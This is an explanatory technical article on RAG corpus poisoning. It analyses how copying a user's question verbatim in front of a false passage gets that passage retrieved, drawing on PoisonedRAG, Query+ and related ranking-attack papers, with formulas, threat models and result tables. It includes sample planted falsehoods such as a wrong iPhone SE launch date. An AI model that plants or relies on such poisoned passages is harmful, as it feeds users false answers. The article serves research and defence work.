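# Copying the user's question into a planted passage to get it retrieved

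## What the tactic is and where it came from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document store before it answers a question, so anyone who can add text to the store can influence the answers. One simple way is to copy, word for word, a question that users are likely to ask, put the copy at the front of a passage containing a false claim, and add the passage to the store. The copied question raises the passage's score in the search step, so the model is likely to read the false claim when someone asks that question. Web search researchers had already studied a closely related tactic, called Query+, when security researchers applied this one to RAG in 2024.

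### How a RAG system arrives at an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. A language model holds factual knowledge in its parameters, where it is hard to update or trace to a source. Lewis and colleagues connected such a model to an external body of text that it could search, and found that the combination produced more specific and more factual language than a strong model using its parameters alone.

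The retriever, the search component, first scores the passages in the store against the user's question and returns the k highest-scoring ones, the top-k. The language model then answers the question with those passages as context. Most later work on copied questions in RAG builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which set k to 5 by default. One of its stores held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, and only the five retrieved for a question could affect the answer, which is why rank matters so much to an attacker.

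Retrievers come in two main families. A lexical retriever scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. BM25, the standard method, treats both texts as unordered bags of words and looks for exact matches. It is fast, and Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) note in *Order-Disorder* that production systems still widely use it for the first pass over a collection. But it misses synonyms, so the word "automobile" in a question adds nothing to the score of a passage that only uses the word "car".

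A dense retriever is designed to compare meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns the question into a vector, or embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The same encoder or a second one does this for every passage, and the retriever scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's. Because this score doesn't count shared words, a passage can score well with few words in common with the question, and it is less obvious than with BM25 that a verbatim copy of the question should help.

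Many stores take in text from people the operator does not know. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker can edit Wikipedia pages if the store draws on Wikipedia, publish fake news or put up a website if it draws on the web, or add documents as an insider if it belongs to a company. Anyone with write access to a shared folder that feeds a company's search tool could also add text this way. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they describe as conservative, that malicious edits are possible on 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Their main experiments put the passages directly into a research copy of the store, so they test what happens once the text is in the store but not how hard it is to get it there.

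### A planted passage has two jobs

In one published example, the target question (the one whose answer the attacker wants to falsify) was "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?" Zou and colleagues give 31 March 2016 as the correct answer and 15 April 2015 as the false one. Their planted passage opens with the question, word for word, followed by three short sentences in the style of a press release that give the false date as the phone's launch date. When the RAG system ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it answered with the false date.

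The planted passage contains false information but no instructions to the model. The attacker relies on the model to use that information as it would any other context. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Write Q for the target question and I for the false text; the planted passage is then Q followed by I. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that such a passage has to meet:

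- The retrieval condition: the passage must reach the top-k for the target question.
- The generation condition: the language model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. Zou and colleagues ask for this with the passage as the only context, on the reasoning that the false answer then also becomes more likely when other passages stand beside it.

A planted passage has to be retrieved and then mislead the model, and text that does one may fail at the other. A passage containing only the question matches it very well but contains no answer. In tests by Zou and colleagues, such passages filled the top five retrieval results but almost never changed the system's answer. False text without the question can mislead a model that reads it, but it may rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore combine the question, which gets the passage retrieved, with false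 text that misleads the model.

The question prefix is there to get the passage retrieved. They argue that no text is more similar to the target question than the question itself, and that putting it in front of the false text should not weaken what that text asserts. They suspect that the prefix also helps a little in getting the model to give the false answer. This is one of two explanations they offer for why the plain copied question sometimes led to more false answers than a prefix they had computed specifically for the retriever.

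### What the attacker knows

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can do. In the main setting of *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker

- chooses the target question, and so knows its exact wording;
- chooses the false answer;
- can add a few passages to the store, five per target question by default;
- cannot read the passages already in the store;
- cannot see the retriever's parameters or send it queries;
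- cannot see the language model's parameters or send it queries.

Zou and colleagues call this the black-box setting. The attacker cannot check how a planted passage ranks. Their white-box setting differs only in that the attacker has the retriever's parameters. This is plausible because many systems use public retrievers that anyone can download. NVIDIA's RAG tool ChatRTX, for example, uses one by default. An attacker with the parameters can compute a prefix that scores even higher than the question. In the iPhone example, this prefix is a string of broken phrases instead of the readable question in the black-box passage.

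The first item on the list makes the attacker's task easier than it would be outside the laboratory. In the basic experiment, the copied question is the same string as the user's question. In practice, an attacker would have to guess the wording, because people ask the same question in many ways.

Some later papers use "black-box" for attackers with much more access than the one in *PoisonedRAG*, who gets no feedback. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of how planted instructions reach a model through retrieval, the black-box attacker has no access to model parameters but may call the embedding model up to 150,000 times while refining the text. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) use the term for an attacker who tries to identify a system's embedding model by sending queries and seeing which documents come back, without their order or scores.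 Both of these attackers get feedback, so their success rates don't show how well an attack would work without it.

### From term spam to Query+ to RAG

Term spam is the old trick of filling a web page with words that people are likely to search for. Search engines later began to use neural ranking models, which usually take a shortlist of a hundred or a thousand documents, chosen by a method that needs less computation (often BM25), and reorder it by relevance. Researchers who devised subtle ways to fool these models then brought term spam back into the literature as a crude baseline for comparison.

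In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed raising a document's ranking by replacing its most influential words with synonyms. One of their baselines instead overwrote a run of words at a random place in the document with words from the query. On long web documents, this baseline moved 93.1% of the targets up the ranking, against 96.7% for the synonym method. On short passages, the baseline did better, with 99.5% against 91.4%. It was also far easier to detect. At the most lenient threshold in the paper, a spam detector flagged 81.0% of the documents altered with query words and 7.1% of those altered with synonyms.

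A few months later, *Order-Disorder* inserted the whole query as a sentence of its own. Liu and colleagues call this Query+ and describe it as the intuitive and straightforward way to raise a passage's rank. It again served as a baseline, this time for a method that composes short, inconspicuous trigger phrases. For each query, the team took five passages from the very bottom of a ranker's list of a thousand and added the query or a trigger at the front. Against a ranker called MiniLM, Query+ brought 89.8% of these irrelevant passages into the top hundred, and the composed triggers brought 15.2%. In a separate comparison, 81.8% of the passages reached the upper ranks with the query at the front, 64.8% with it in the middle, and 61.8% with it at the end.

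Query+ ranked passages much higher, but Liu and colleagues still preferred their own method because Query+ was conspicuous. At a threshold where a spam detector flagged 14% of their triggers, it flagged 80% of the Query+ passages, and human annotators noticed most of those too. The inserted queries read fluently, but they stood out because the passages were about unrelated subjects. This finding does not directly apply to RAG, because the false text in a planted passage is about the question placed before it.

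Two papers from the following year show the baseline coming into general use. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) credits Query+ to *Order-Disorder* and defines it as putting the query text at the very beginning of the target document. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a looser variant that puts terms from a group of related queries at the start of the document. This variant was the best of the paper's baselines, with 94.9% of the documents rising for at least half of the queries in their group. That share fell to 50.1% after four rounds against a simulated search engine that treated documents that rose suddenly as suspect and retrained on them as bad examples.

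Zou and colleagues posted the first version of *PoisonedRAG* in February 2024. The tactic changed in two ways in the move from ranking to RAG. An attacker on RAG writes the whole passage and can fit the false text to the question, rather than promoting an existing document with its own content as in the ranking papers. The planted passage also has to outrank every genuine passage in the store at the retrieval step, whereas the rankers in those studies reordered a shortlist. The ranking results therefore made it plausible, but could not show, that a copied question would work in RAG.

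Zou and colleagues call the idea simple and straightforward, and suggest that it could serve as a baseline for future work on more advanced attacks. Their paper, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, has since served as one, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* compares its own method with a baseline that is again called Query+.

### How the studies count success

Because a planted passage has two jobs, the studies need two kinds of measure. Suppose an attacker plants five passages for a question, the system retrieves five, and four of those five are planted. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that are planted, is 4/5. Recall, the share of planted passages that the system retrieved, is also 4/5. Retrieval F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

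F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

Precision, recall and F1 are equal whenever the attacker plants as many passages as the system retrieves, which is the default in *PoisonedRAG*. Otherwise they differ. If the system retrieves ten passages, including all five planted ones, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.5, and F1 drops to 0.67. F1 values from experiments that retrieve different numbers of passages are therefore not directly comparable.

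Studies that plant a single passage per question can use a simpler measure, the hit rate, which some papers call Recall@k. It is the share of target questions for which the planted passage is among the top k passages retrieved.

Attack success rate is the share of target questions that the system answers with the attacker's chosen answer, so it covers the whole process from search to answer. Zou and colleagues count a success when the reply contains the chosen answer as a string, which can both count failures as successes and miss real successes. Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams had done so in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber in ours. This counted as a success because the reply contained "John Williams". In another case, the chosen answer was "2" and the automatic count missed the reply "two seasons". Zou and colleagues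 also judged the replies by hand for five language models on the Wikipedia store with 2.7 million passages. For passages with the copied question, the manual and automatic success rates differed by at most five percentage points.

The ranking papers use the same phrase for something much weaker. In *Order-Disorder*, an attack succeeds if the passage moves up the list at all, and by that standard Query+ succeeded every time. A passage that climbs from rank 998 to rank 700 counts as a success, but a RAG system that retrieves five passages would never pass it to the language model.

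## Why a copied question raises the retrieval score

A copied question gives a lexical retriever every word of the question to match. In a dense retriever, it moves the passage's vector towards the question's. How far the score rises depends on the false text that follows the copy. Whether the rise is enough to get the passage retrieved depends on the genuine passages in the store.

### Word matching with BM25

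BM25 gives a passage D some credit for each word of the question Q that it contains, and adds up the credit:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k1 + 1) / (f(q, D) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl))

The sum runs over the words q of the question. The other symbols are:

- f(q, D): the number of times the word q occurs in the passage.
- |D| and avgdl: the length of the passage in words, and the average length of the passages in the store.
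- IDF(q): the word's rarity weight, or inverse document frequency. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the store and n is the number that contain the word.
- k1: a constant that controls how much further occurrences of the same word add.
- b: a constant from 0 to 1 that controls how much the score depends on length. At 0, length makes no difference.

Rare words count far more than common ones. In a store of 2,681,468 passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a rarity weight of about 7.9, compared with about 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of all passages.

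*Off the Beaten Path* (2016), a study of alternatives to word-based search, and *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which looked up lines from shop receipts in a search index, both set k1 to 1.2 and b to 0.75. With these values and a passage of average length, the formula reduces to the rarity weight times 2.2f / (f + 1.2), where f is the number of occurrences:

| Occurrences of the question word | Credit, as a multiple of its rarity weight |
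|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 1.571 |
| Very many | Approaches 2.2 |

A single occurrence gets a credit of exactly 1 because of the factor (k1 + 1). *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) explains that some versions of BM25 include this factor for that purpose.

The question prefix raises a question word's credit from 0 to 1 if the false text lacks that word, but only from 1 to 1.375 if the false text already contains it once. The prefix therefore helps most when the false text lacks the question's words, especially the rare ones.

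A text that answers a question usually names its subject, so it often already contains some of the question's key words. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", Zou and colleagues give a 41-word false text claiming that Tim Cook took the job. It contains "OpenAI" twice and "CEO" once. In a passage of average length, putting the question in front of this text would raise the credit for "CEO" from 1 to 1.375 and for "OpenAI" from 1.375 to 1.571. If the two words were equally rare, their combined credit would grow by about 24%. The question also adds "who" and "is", but such common words add little to the score. The copied question would help more if the false text mentioned only "the company" and its "new boss".

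Word order has no effect on the score, since the formula contains only counts. The question's words would raise the score by the same amount at the end of the passage or scattered through it.

The length added by the copied question slightly reduces the gain in score. For example, a false text might have 41 words and the question 9, in a store where the average passage has 50. A question word that occurs once in the false text contributes 1.08 before the copy and 1.375 after it. It would contribute 1.45 after the copy if the copy added no length. The added length would outweigh the added occurrence only if the false text already contained the word at least seven times.

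The same formula makes it hard to write one passage that ranks highly for many different questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, computing passages with a high average BM25 score over a group of questions. This produced texts such as "what" repeated 50 times, and adding 50 such passages to the store did not change BM25's retrieval performance. Repeating a common word adds at most 2.2 times the word's rarity weight, which is small. A question prefix avoids this limit because it targets one question and includes that question's rare words.

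### Is a question most similar to itself?

Whether the target question really "is most similar to itself", as Zou and colleagues put it, depends on how a dense retriever computes similarity.

Most dense retrievers are dual encoders, which encode questions and passages separately, using either one shared encoder or two. This lets a system encode millions of passages in advance and encode only the question when someone asks it. Zhong and colleagues write E_q(Q) for the question's vector and E_p(D) for a passage's. Retrievers commonly compare the two vectors by dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine alone, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when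 they point in opposite directions.

If the same encoder handles both questions and passages, the system scores passages by cosine similarity, and the planted passage contains only the user's question, then the question and passage have identical vectors. Their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, so no other passage can score higher.

With separate encoders for questions and passages, a copied question is not guaranteed to get the highest score. The two networks may map the same string to vectors, E_q(Q) and E_p(Q), that point in different directions. Developers often train these networks on pairs of questions and relevant passages, so that a question's vector ends up close to the vectors of passages that answer it. This training does not require a passage that merely repeats the question to score above the others.

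Dot-product scoring can also rank another passage above an exact copy of the question, even with a shared encoder. A passage whose vector is twice as long as the question's and has a cosine of 0.6 with it scores 1.2 times as high as the question does against itself. Zhong and colleagues computed 50 passages that reached the top 20 for 99.4% of test questions on Contriever, a public dense retriever. Those passages had unusually long vectors, and their success rate fell to zero when the researchers switched the scoring to cosine similarity. The switch also lowered the retriever's accuracy on the original store from 56.7% to 49.8%.

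Zou and colleagues used Contriever and the dot product by default, so the claim was not guaranteed in their main experiments. It was still a good approximation, since passages containing only the question filled the top five results. But adding the false text moves the passage's vector away from the question's under any scoring method.

### How far the prefix moves the vector

A simplified model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each token has a fixed vector and that the embedding of a text is the average of its token vectors. Take a question of 9 tokens and a false text of 41, and write **q** for the average vector of the question and **i** for that of the false text. The vector of the planted passage is then

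**p** = (9**q** + 41**i**) / 50

Assume also that **q** and **i** are equally long, and let c be the cosine between them, which is the score of the false text on its own. The cosine between the question and the whole planted passage is

(9 + 41c) / √(9² + 41² + 2 × 9 × 41 × c)

For c = 0.6 this is 33.6 / 46.96, or about 0.72. Other starting points give:

| Cosine of the false text alone | With the question prefix | Gain |
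|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

As with BM25, the prefix adds most to a text that has little in common with the question. But an unrelated text still only reaches 0.21, because 41 of its 50 tokens move the average away from the question. In this model, the prefix usefully raises the score of a false text that is already close to the question, but it can't make up for a text being on the wrong subject.

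The gain shrinks as the false text gets longer. If the false text had 191 tokens instead of 41, the same prefix would raise a cosine of 0.6 to only 0.63. Zou and colleagues asked for false texts of about 30 words, so the question made up a sizeable part of each planted passage.

The gain is slightly smaller with the dot product than with cosine similarity. If **q** and **i** both have length 1, the dot product rises from 0.6 to 0.67, while the cosine rises to 0.72. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and the shorter length reduces the dot product but does not affect the cosine.

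In a real encoder, unlike in this model, each token's vector depends on the text around it. The words of the question therefore get different vectors in front of a false text than they do alone, and the false text's vectors change too. This could make the real gain larger or smaller than the calculated one.

Many encoders also do not average the token vectors when they combine them into one, a step called "pooling". Contriever does, but four of the six retrievers in the main comparison in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Others use the vector of the last token, including four of the eight models trained as retrievers in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026). In these designs, one token's vector has to represent the whole text, and the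 question's share of the tokens does not directly determine its share of the embedding.

The averaging model is still a reasonable first approximation. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* cites evidence that pooling makes embeddings less sensitive to token order, which fits the idea that each token contributes something regardless of its position.

### The score to beat

Whether a cosine of 0.72 is high enough for retrieval depends on the scores of the genuine passages. A single planted passage reaches the top-k if it outscores the k-th best genuine passage. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* calls that genuine passage's score the corpus competition for the question.

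Suppose that a system retrieves five passages and that the five best genuine ones score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68. A planted passage must then score above 0.68 to be retrieved. The false text from the example above scores 0.60 on its own, so it isn't retrieved. With the question added as a prefix, the text is still far from identical to the question, but it scores 0.72, which is enough to take fourth place and push out the passage at 0.68.

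The same increase from 0.60 to 0.72 could also make no difference. If the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.55, the false text would be retrieved even without the prefix. If it scored 0.75, the planted passage would not be retrieved even with the prefix. Corpus competition tends to be low when a store holds little about the subject of the question and high when it holds many relevant passages, and it varied between collections in later measurements. An attacker who can't read the store doesn't know in advance how high it is.

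Filling all five places is harder than taking one. If the attacker in this example planted five passages that each scored 0.72, three genuine passages would still rank above them, and only two of the planted passages would be retrieved. To fill all five places, each planted passage would have to score above 0.81, the score of the best genuine passage.

### Literal matches, early position and length

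Dense retrievers' scores also depend on surface features of the text, and a question prefix supplies several of them. To measure such effects, Fayyaz and colleagues took facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles and turned them into simple questions, such as where a person was born. For each of 250 questions per test, they built two documents that differed in one feature and compared the scores.

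One of these tests varied the spelling of names. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a document that called the man "Seyhun" scored higher than one that called him "Houshang Seyhoun", although both gave his date of birth. Across the questions, documents that used the same form of the name as the question scored higher than documents that used a different form. A passage that copies the question verbatim has this advantage for every word of the question.

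Fayyaz and colleagues found that moving the answer sentence from the start of a document to a later position lowered the document's score in every retriever they compared. Scores also rose when a document mentioned the subject of the question more often. A question prefix is at the front of the passage and adds one more mention of the subject.

Short texts scored higher than long ones. The sentence with the answer scored higher alone than with the rest of the article after it. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to retrievers compressing a text into one vector, where unrelated content dilutes the relevant part. The averaging model shows the same dilution. Adding the question makes a planted passage longer, but it can still be short compared with the other passages in the store. A 30-word false text and a 9-word question total 39 words, while *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* gives an average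 of 79 words for the Wikipedia passages that Zou and colleagues also used.

These comparisons use paired t-tests, which measure how consistently one version outscored the other, not how many places a passage would rise in a real document store's ranking.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several features in one document. It gave the subject's name twice, then a sentence that mentioned the subject but did not answer the question. The competing document contained the answer in a sentence with four unrelated sentences on either side. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs. When the first document also included a sentence with a false answer, it outscored the document with the true answer every time.

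The comparison favored the repeated text, because most of the text around the true answer was about something else. A genuine passage that stays on its subject would score much higher. The repeated text was also a name, not a whole question. The experiment shows that surface features can outweigh the presence of an answer, but it doesn't show how often a planted passage would outrank the genuine passages in an ordinary document store.

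In newer work, Yu and colleagues trained eight language models as retrievers on questions whose answers lay at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the documents. All eight came to favour the position from their training. When the training mixture was balanced, the position of the answer mattered much less. This suggests that the advantage of early position comes largely from the training data. MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions that developers often use to train retrievers, has most of its relevant text near the start of documents, so retrievers trained on it are likely to favour the front.

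Yu and colleagues moved the relevant text through ten positions in the same document. In two models trained on early answers, the best and worst positions differed by only about 0.02 in cosine similarity, compared with the 0.12 that the prefix added in the averaging example. A difference this small can still decide the ranking when many passages have similar scores. On a 0 to 1 scale of ranking quality, one of the two models scored 0.67 when the answer came early in the passage and 0.41 when it came late.

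*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark on which ten recent embedding models showed a widespread position effect that grew stronger in longer documents. The benchmark's length groups run from 512 to 2,048 tokens, while a typical planted passage has perhaps 50. In a text that short, the copied question's literal match with the user's question probably matters more than its position at the front.

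### A legitimate use of the same idea: doc2query

Search engineers also add questions to documents for honest reasons. In *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a method called doc2query to address BM25's inability to match synonyms. They trained a model on about 500,000 pairs of search queries and relevant passages to predict what people might ask to find a given passage. They then added ten predicted queries to the end of every passage, without marking them off from the original text, and searched the expanded passages with BM25 as before.

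For a passage about temperatures and rainfall in Washington DC, the model predicted the query "weather in washington dc", although the word "weather" did not occur in the passage. The real query paired with the passage was "what is the temperature in washington".

On MS MARCO, doc2query raised BM25's score from 18.4 to 21.5. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if there is none in the top ten, and the reported score is the average over all queries, multiplied by 100. The share of relevant passages that appeared in BM25's first thousand results rose from 85.3% to 89.3%.

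Nogueira and colleagues also looked at which of the added words helped. Excluding very common words such as "the", 69% of the predicted words already occurred in the passage and 31% were new. Adding only the new words raised the score from 18.4 to 18.8, and adding only the repeated ones raised it to 19.7.

This only appears to conflict with BM25, in which adding a missing word raises the score more than repeating one already there. The model produced more than twice as many repeated words as new ones, and ten queries can repeat a key word several times. The model also had to guess the new words, which help only if the user types them. An attacker who knows the exact question doesn't have to guess, so every added word matches.

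Doc2query also differs from the attack because it adds predicted queries to every passage in the collection, so no passage gains an advantage merely from having them. An attacker adds the question only to the planted passage. BM25 treats the added words the same way in both cases, since its formula does not depend on whether the passage answers the question truthfully.

Later versions of doc2query add more queries or choose them more carefully. A successor built on a newer language model added 40 queries to each text, according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). *Doc2Query++* (2025) describes a variant that scores each predicted query for relevance to its document and keeps only those above a threshold. The method *Doc2Query++* itself proposes uses the document's topics and keywords to guide the predictions, and combines two indexes when using the predicted queries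 for dense retrieval.

Adding text does not always improve a search system. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (2023) tested several ways of expanding queries and documents with a language model. These typically helped weaker systems, such as the early dense retriever DPR, and hurt stronger ones, especially large models that reorder a list of results. Those expansions were the model's guesses, whereas a copied question repeats the user's exact words, so the losses may not carry over.

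## The original experiment, with and without the question

If the averaging model is roughly right, a copied question should matter most for false texts that rank slightly too low to be retrieved on their own, and hardly at all for those that already outrank the genuine passages. Zou and colleagues found both cases when they planted false texts, with and without the question, in three large stores and counted how many the retriever returned. In two of the stores, adding the question at least doubled that number. In the third, nearly all the false texts reached the top five without it.

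### How the experiment worked

The three stores come from public datasets that researchers use to test question answering. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia. MS MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from web pages found through Microsoft's Bing search engine.

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each dataset, in ten rounds of ten. They used only closed questions, which have a specific factual answer. One was "Who wrote the theme song for mission impossible?" They had GPT-4 write a wrong answer to each question (here, John Williams instead of Lalo Schifrin) and checked by hand that it differed from the correct one.

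GPT-4 also wrote the false texts, five for each question. The researchers gave each text to a language model as its only context and asked GPT-4 for a new one if the model didn't give the wrong answer. On average this took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts, depending on the dataset. This step selected texts for their effect on the model, not for how well they would rank. But GPT-4 was given the question when it wrote them, so they probably share more words with the question than independently written texts would. That makes the false text alone a fairly strong baseline for the prefix to improve on.

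The main comparison used the default settings, with five planted and five retrieved passages per question, so F1 is the share of retrieved passages that were planted. Each dataset had 500 planted passages, so an F1 of 0.96 means that about 480 of them reached the top five for their question.

### What the question adds

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text alone | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
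| Question plus false text | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Question alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computed prefix plus false text (white-box) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The first two rows differ only in the question prefix. On Natural Questions, about 260 of the 500 false texts missed the top five without the question in front, and about 20 missed it with the question. On MS MARCO, misses fell from about 320 to 55. These differences are far too large to be due to chance in which 100 questions the researchers drew.

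On Natural Questions, the top five results contained an average of 2.6 genuine passages when the attacker planted only the false texts, and 0.2 when each text began with the question. On MS MARCO, the average fell from 3.2 to 0.55.

Zou and colleagues give an example in which a genuine passage was still retrieved. The target question was "Who wrote the song what child is this?" and the planted passages named John Newton. One of the five retrieved passages was a genuine text that opens with the song's title, calls it a Christmas carol and credits the lyrics to William Chatterton Dix. It repeats the title and answers the question in its first sentence, features that also help a planted passage.

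The HotpotQA results provide almost no evidence about the prefix's effect, even though F1 with the prefix is perfect. The false texts alone already filled 99% of the places, so adding the question could bring in only about five more of the 500 planted passages. The same limit applies to every other HotpotQA figure below.

Zou and colleagues do not explain why the false texts did so well on HotpotQA. One likely reason is that its questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, so a genuine passage tends to cover only part of the question, while GPT-4 wrote each false text to answer all of it. Corpus competition was therefore probably low for these questions.

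### How much of this is the exact wording?

Comparing the first two rows doesn't separate the effect of the question's exact wording from the effect of adding any sentence on the same subject. The experiment did not include the test needed to separate them, which would put a reworded question or a statement about the subject before the false text.

The closest test of a reworded question is a variant of the white-box attack that used a published method to replace words in the prefix with synonyms, chosen using the retriever's parameters. F1 was 0.91 on Natural Questions, 0.99 on HotpotQA and 0.84 on MS MARCO. These scores are slightly below those for the exact copy and, on the two informative datasets, far above those for the false text alone. A close variant of the question can therefore provide most of the gain. An attacker who reworded the question without access to the retriever might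 do worse, because these synonyms were chosen to suit it.

Another comparison in the paper shows that the text around the question also matters. Zou and colleagues adapted a prompt injection attack by placing the target question, word for word, inside an instruction to the language model. These passages also contained the wrong answer, but no false text. Their F1 was 0.73 on Natural Questions and 0.75 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for passages with the question followed by a false text.

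The instruction diluted the question more than a typical false text did, even though it was only about half as long. Its words were unrelated to the question. The averaging model gives the same ordering, since a few unrelated words can move a vector further from the question than a longer text on the question's subject. The result also supports the idea that the prefix and the false text both contribute to the score.

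A passage also needs some connection to the question to be retrieved. As another comparison, the researchers planted strings of text computed solely to make a language model give the wrong answer, and none reached the top five in any of the three stores.

In all these tests, the user's question was identical to the one copied into the passage, so the 0.96 and 0.89 apply to an attacker who predicts the wording perfectly. Zou and colleagues tested reworded questions separately, as a possible defence.

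### F1 and the chance of getting one passage in

F1 is an average over five places, so an F1 of 0.48 doesn't mean there is a 48% chance that a false text reaches the model. The hit rate, here the share of questions with at least one planted passage in the top five, could be 48% if all five false texts reached the top five for 48 of 100 questions and none did for the other 52. It could be 100% if two or three of them reached the top five for every question.

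The paper's answer results narrow this range. With the false texts alone, the system gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the target questions from Natural Questions and 57% of those from MS MARCO. A model would rarely arrive at an arbitrary wrong answer without having read it somewhere, so at least one false text probably reached it for about that many questions or more. This gives rough bounds:

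| Share of questions with at least one planted passage in the top five | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| False text alone | About 69% to 100% | About 57% to 100% |
| Question plus false text | 96% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The lower bounds in the second row come from F1 alone. An average F1 of 0.96 over 100 questions means that at least 96 of them had a planted passage in the top five.

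Adding the question as a prefix doubled the number of planted passages in the top five on Natural Questions, but it can't have doubled the share of questions with at least one planted passage there. That share rose by at most 31 percentage points, and possibly by much less. On MS MARCO, it rose by at most 43 points. The prefix may have done more to push out genuine passages than to get a first planted passage into the top five.

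An attacker who can add only one passage per question cares about the hit rate. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages and found that recall stayed high for every number up to five. With one planted passage, recall equals the hit rate, so a copy of the question followed by a false text probably reached the top five for most questions. Zou and colleagues did not report the same test for false texts without the question. When the system retrieved more than five passages, nearly all of the five planted ones were among them.

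### What the false text costs

Passages containing only the question filled all of the top five places on all three datasets. Adding the false text lowered F1 from 1.0 to 0.96 on Natural Questions and to 0.89 on MS MARCO. The averaging model predicts this dilution, which was small.

The amount of dilution depends on the false text's content and wording. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same question prefix but used false texts by four other language models, each given two sample texts as a guide. On MS MARCO, F1 was 0.88 with texts by PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and 0.84 with texts by GPT-3.5. It was 0.82 with texts by Vicuna-7B and 0.80 with texts by LLaMA-2-7B, both much smaller models. On Natural Questions, the four scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, so the choice of model mattered less.

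The length of the false text made little difference in the range that the researchers tried. Under the averaging model, a longer false text should weaken the effect of the prefix, at least if the text's own similarity to the question stays the same. But a longer text might mention the subject more often and so score better by itself. Or the planted passages may have outscored the genuine ones by enough to be retrieved anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it varied the length of texts that already had the prefix.

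### How much better a computed prefix does

Under the default settings, the white-box attacker's computed prefix did only slightly better than the copied question. It raised F1 by 0.04 on Natural Questions and by 0.05 on MS MARCO, but took about 26 seconds to compute for each passage, while copying a question takes practically no time.

Even this small advantage depended on the scoring method. When Zou and colleagues switched from the dot product to cosine similarity, the copied question did better than the computed prefix:

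| Prefix and scoring method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question, dot product | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Computed prefix, dot product | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Copied question, cosine | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Computed prefix, cosine | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The paper doesn't explain the drop to 0.76. Part of the computed prefix's advantage under the dot product may have come from producing longer vectors, as with Zhong and colleagues' computed passages, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. The copied question scored the same or slightly higher with cosine similarity, so its effect in this experiment doesn't seem to be a by-product of vector length.

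### Other retrievers and the position of the question

The researchers repeated the test, with the question placed before the false text, on two other dense retrievers. One is a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and the other is ANCE, a separate model from 2021. The researchers also tried placing the question after the false text, using the default retriever.

| Setting | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
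|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, question first | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, question first | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| ANCE, question first | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Contriever, question last | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

Planted passages took slightly more of the places after Contriever had extra training on MS MARCO, even though that training might be expected to help it rank genuine MS MARCO passages above them. ANCE gave almost the same results as the two versions of Contriever.

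These tests show that planted passages with the question in front rank highly on all three retrievers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of adding the question, because the paper reports results for the false text alone only with the default retriever. The other two may rank the false texts just as highly without the question. All three retrievers are dense, so the experiment doesn't test the BM25 calculation from the previous section.

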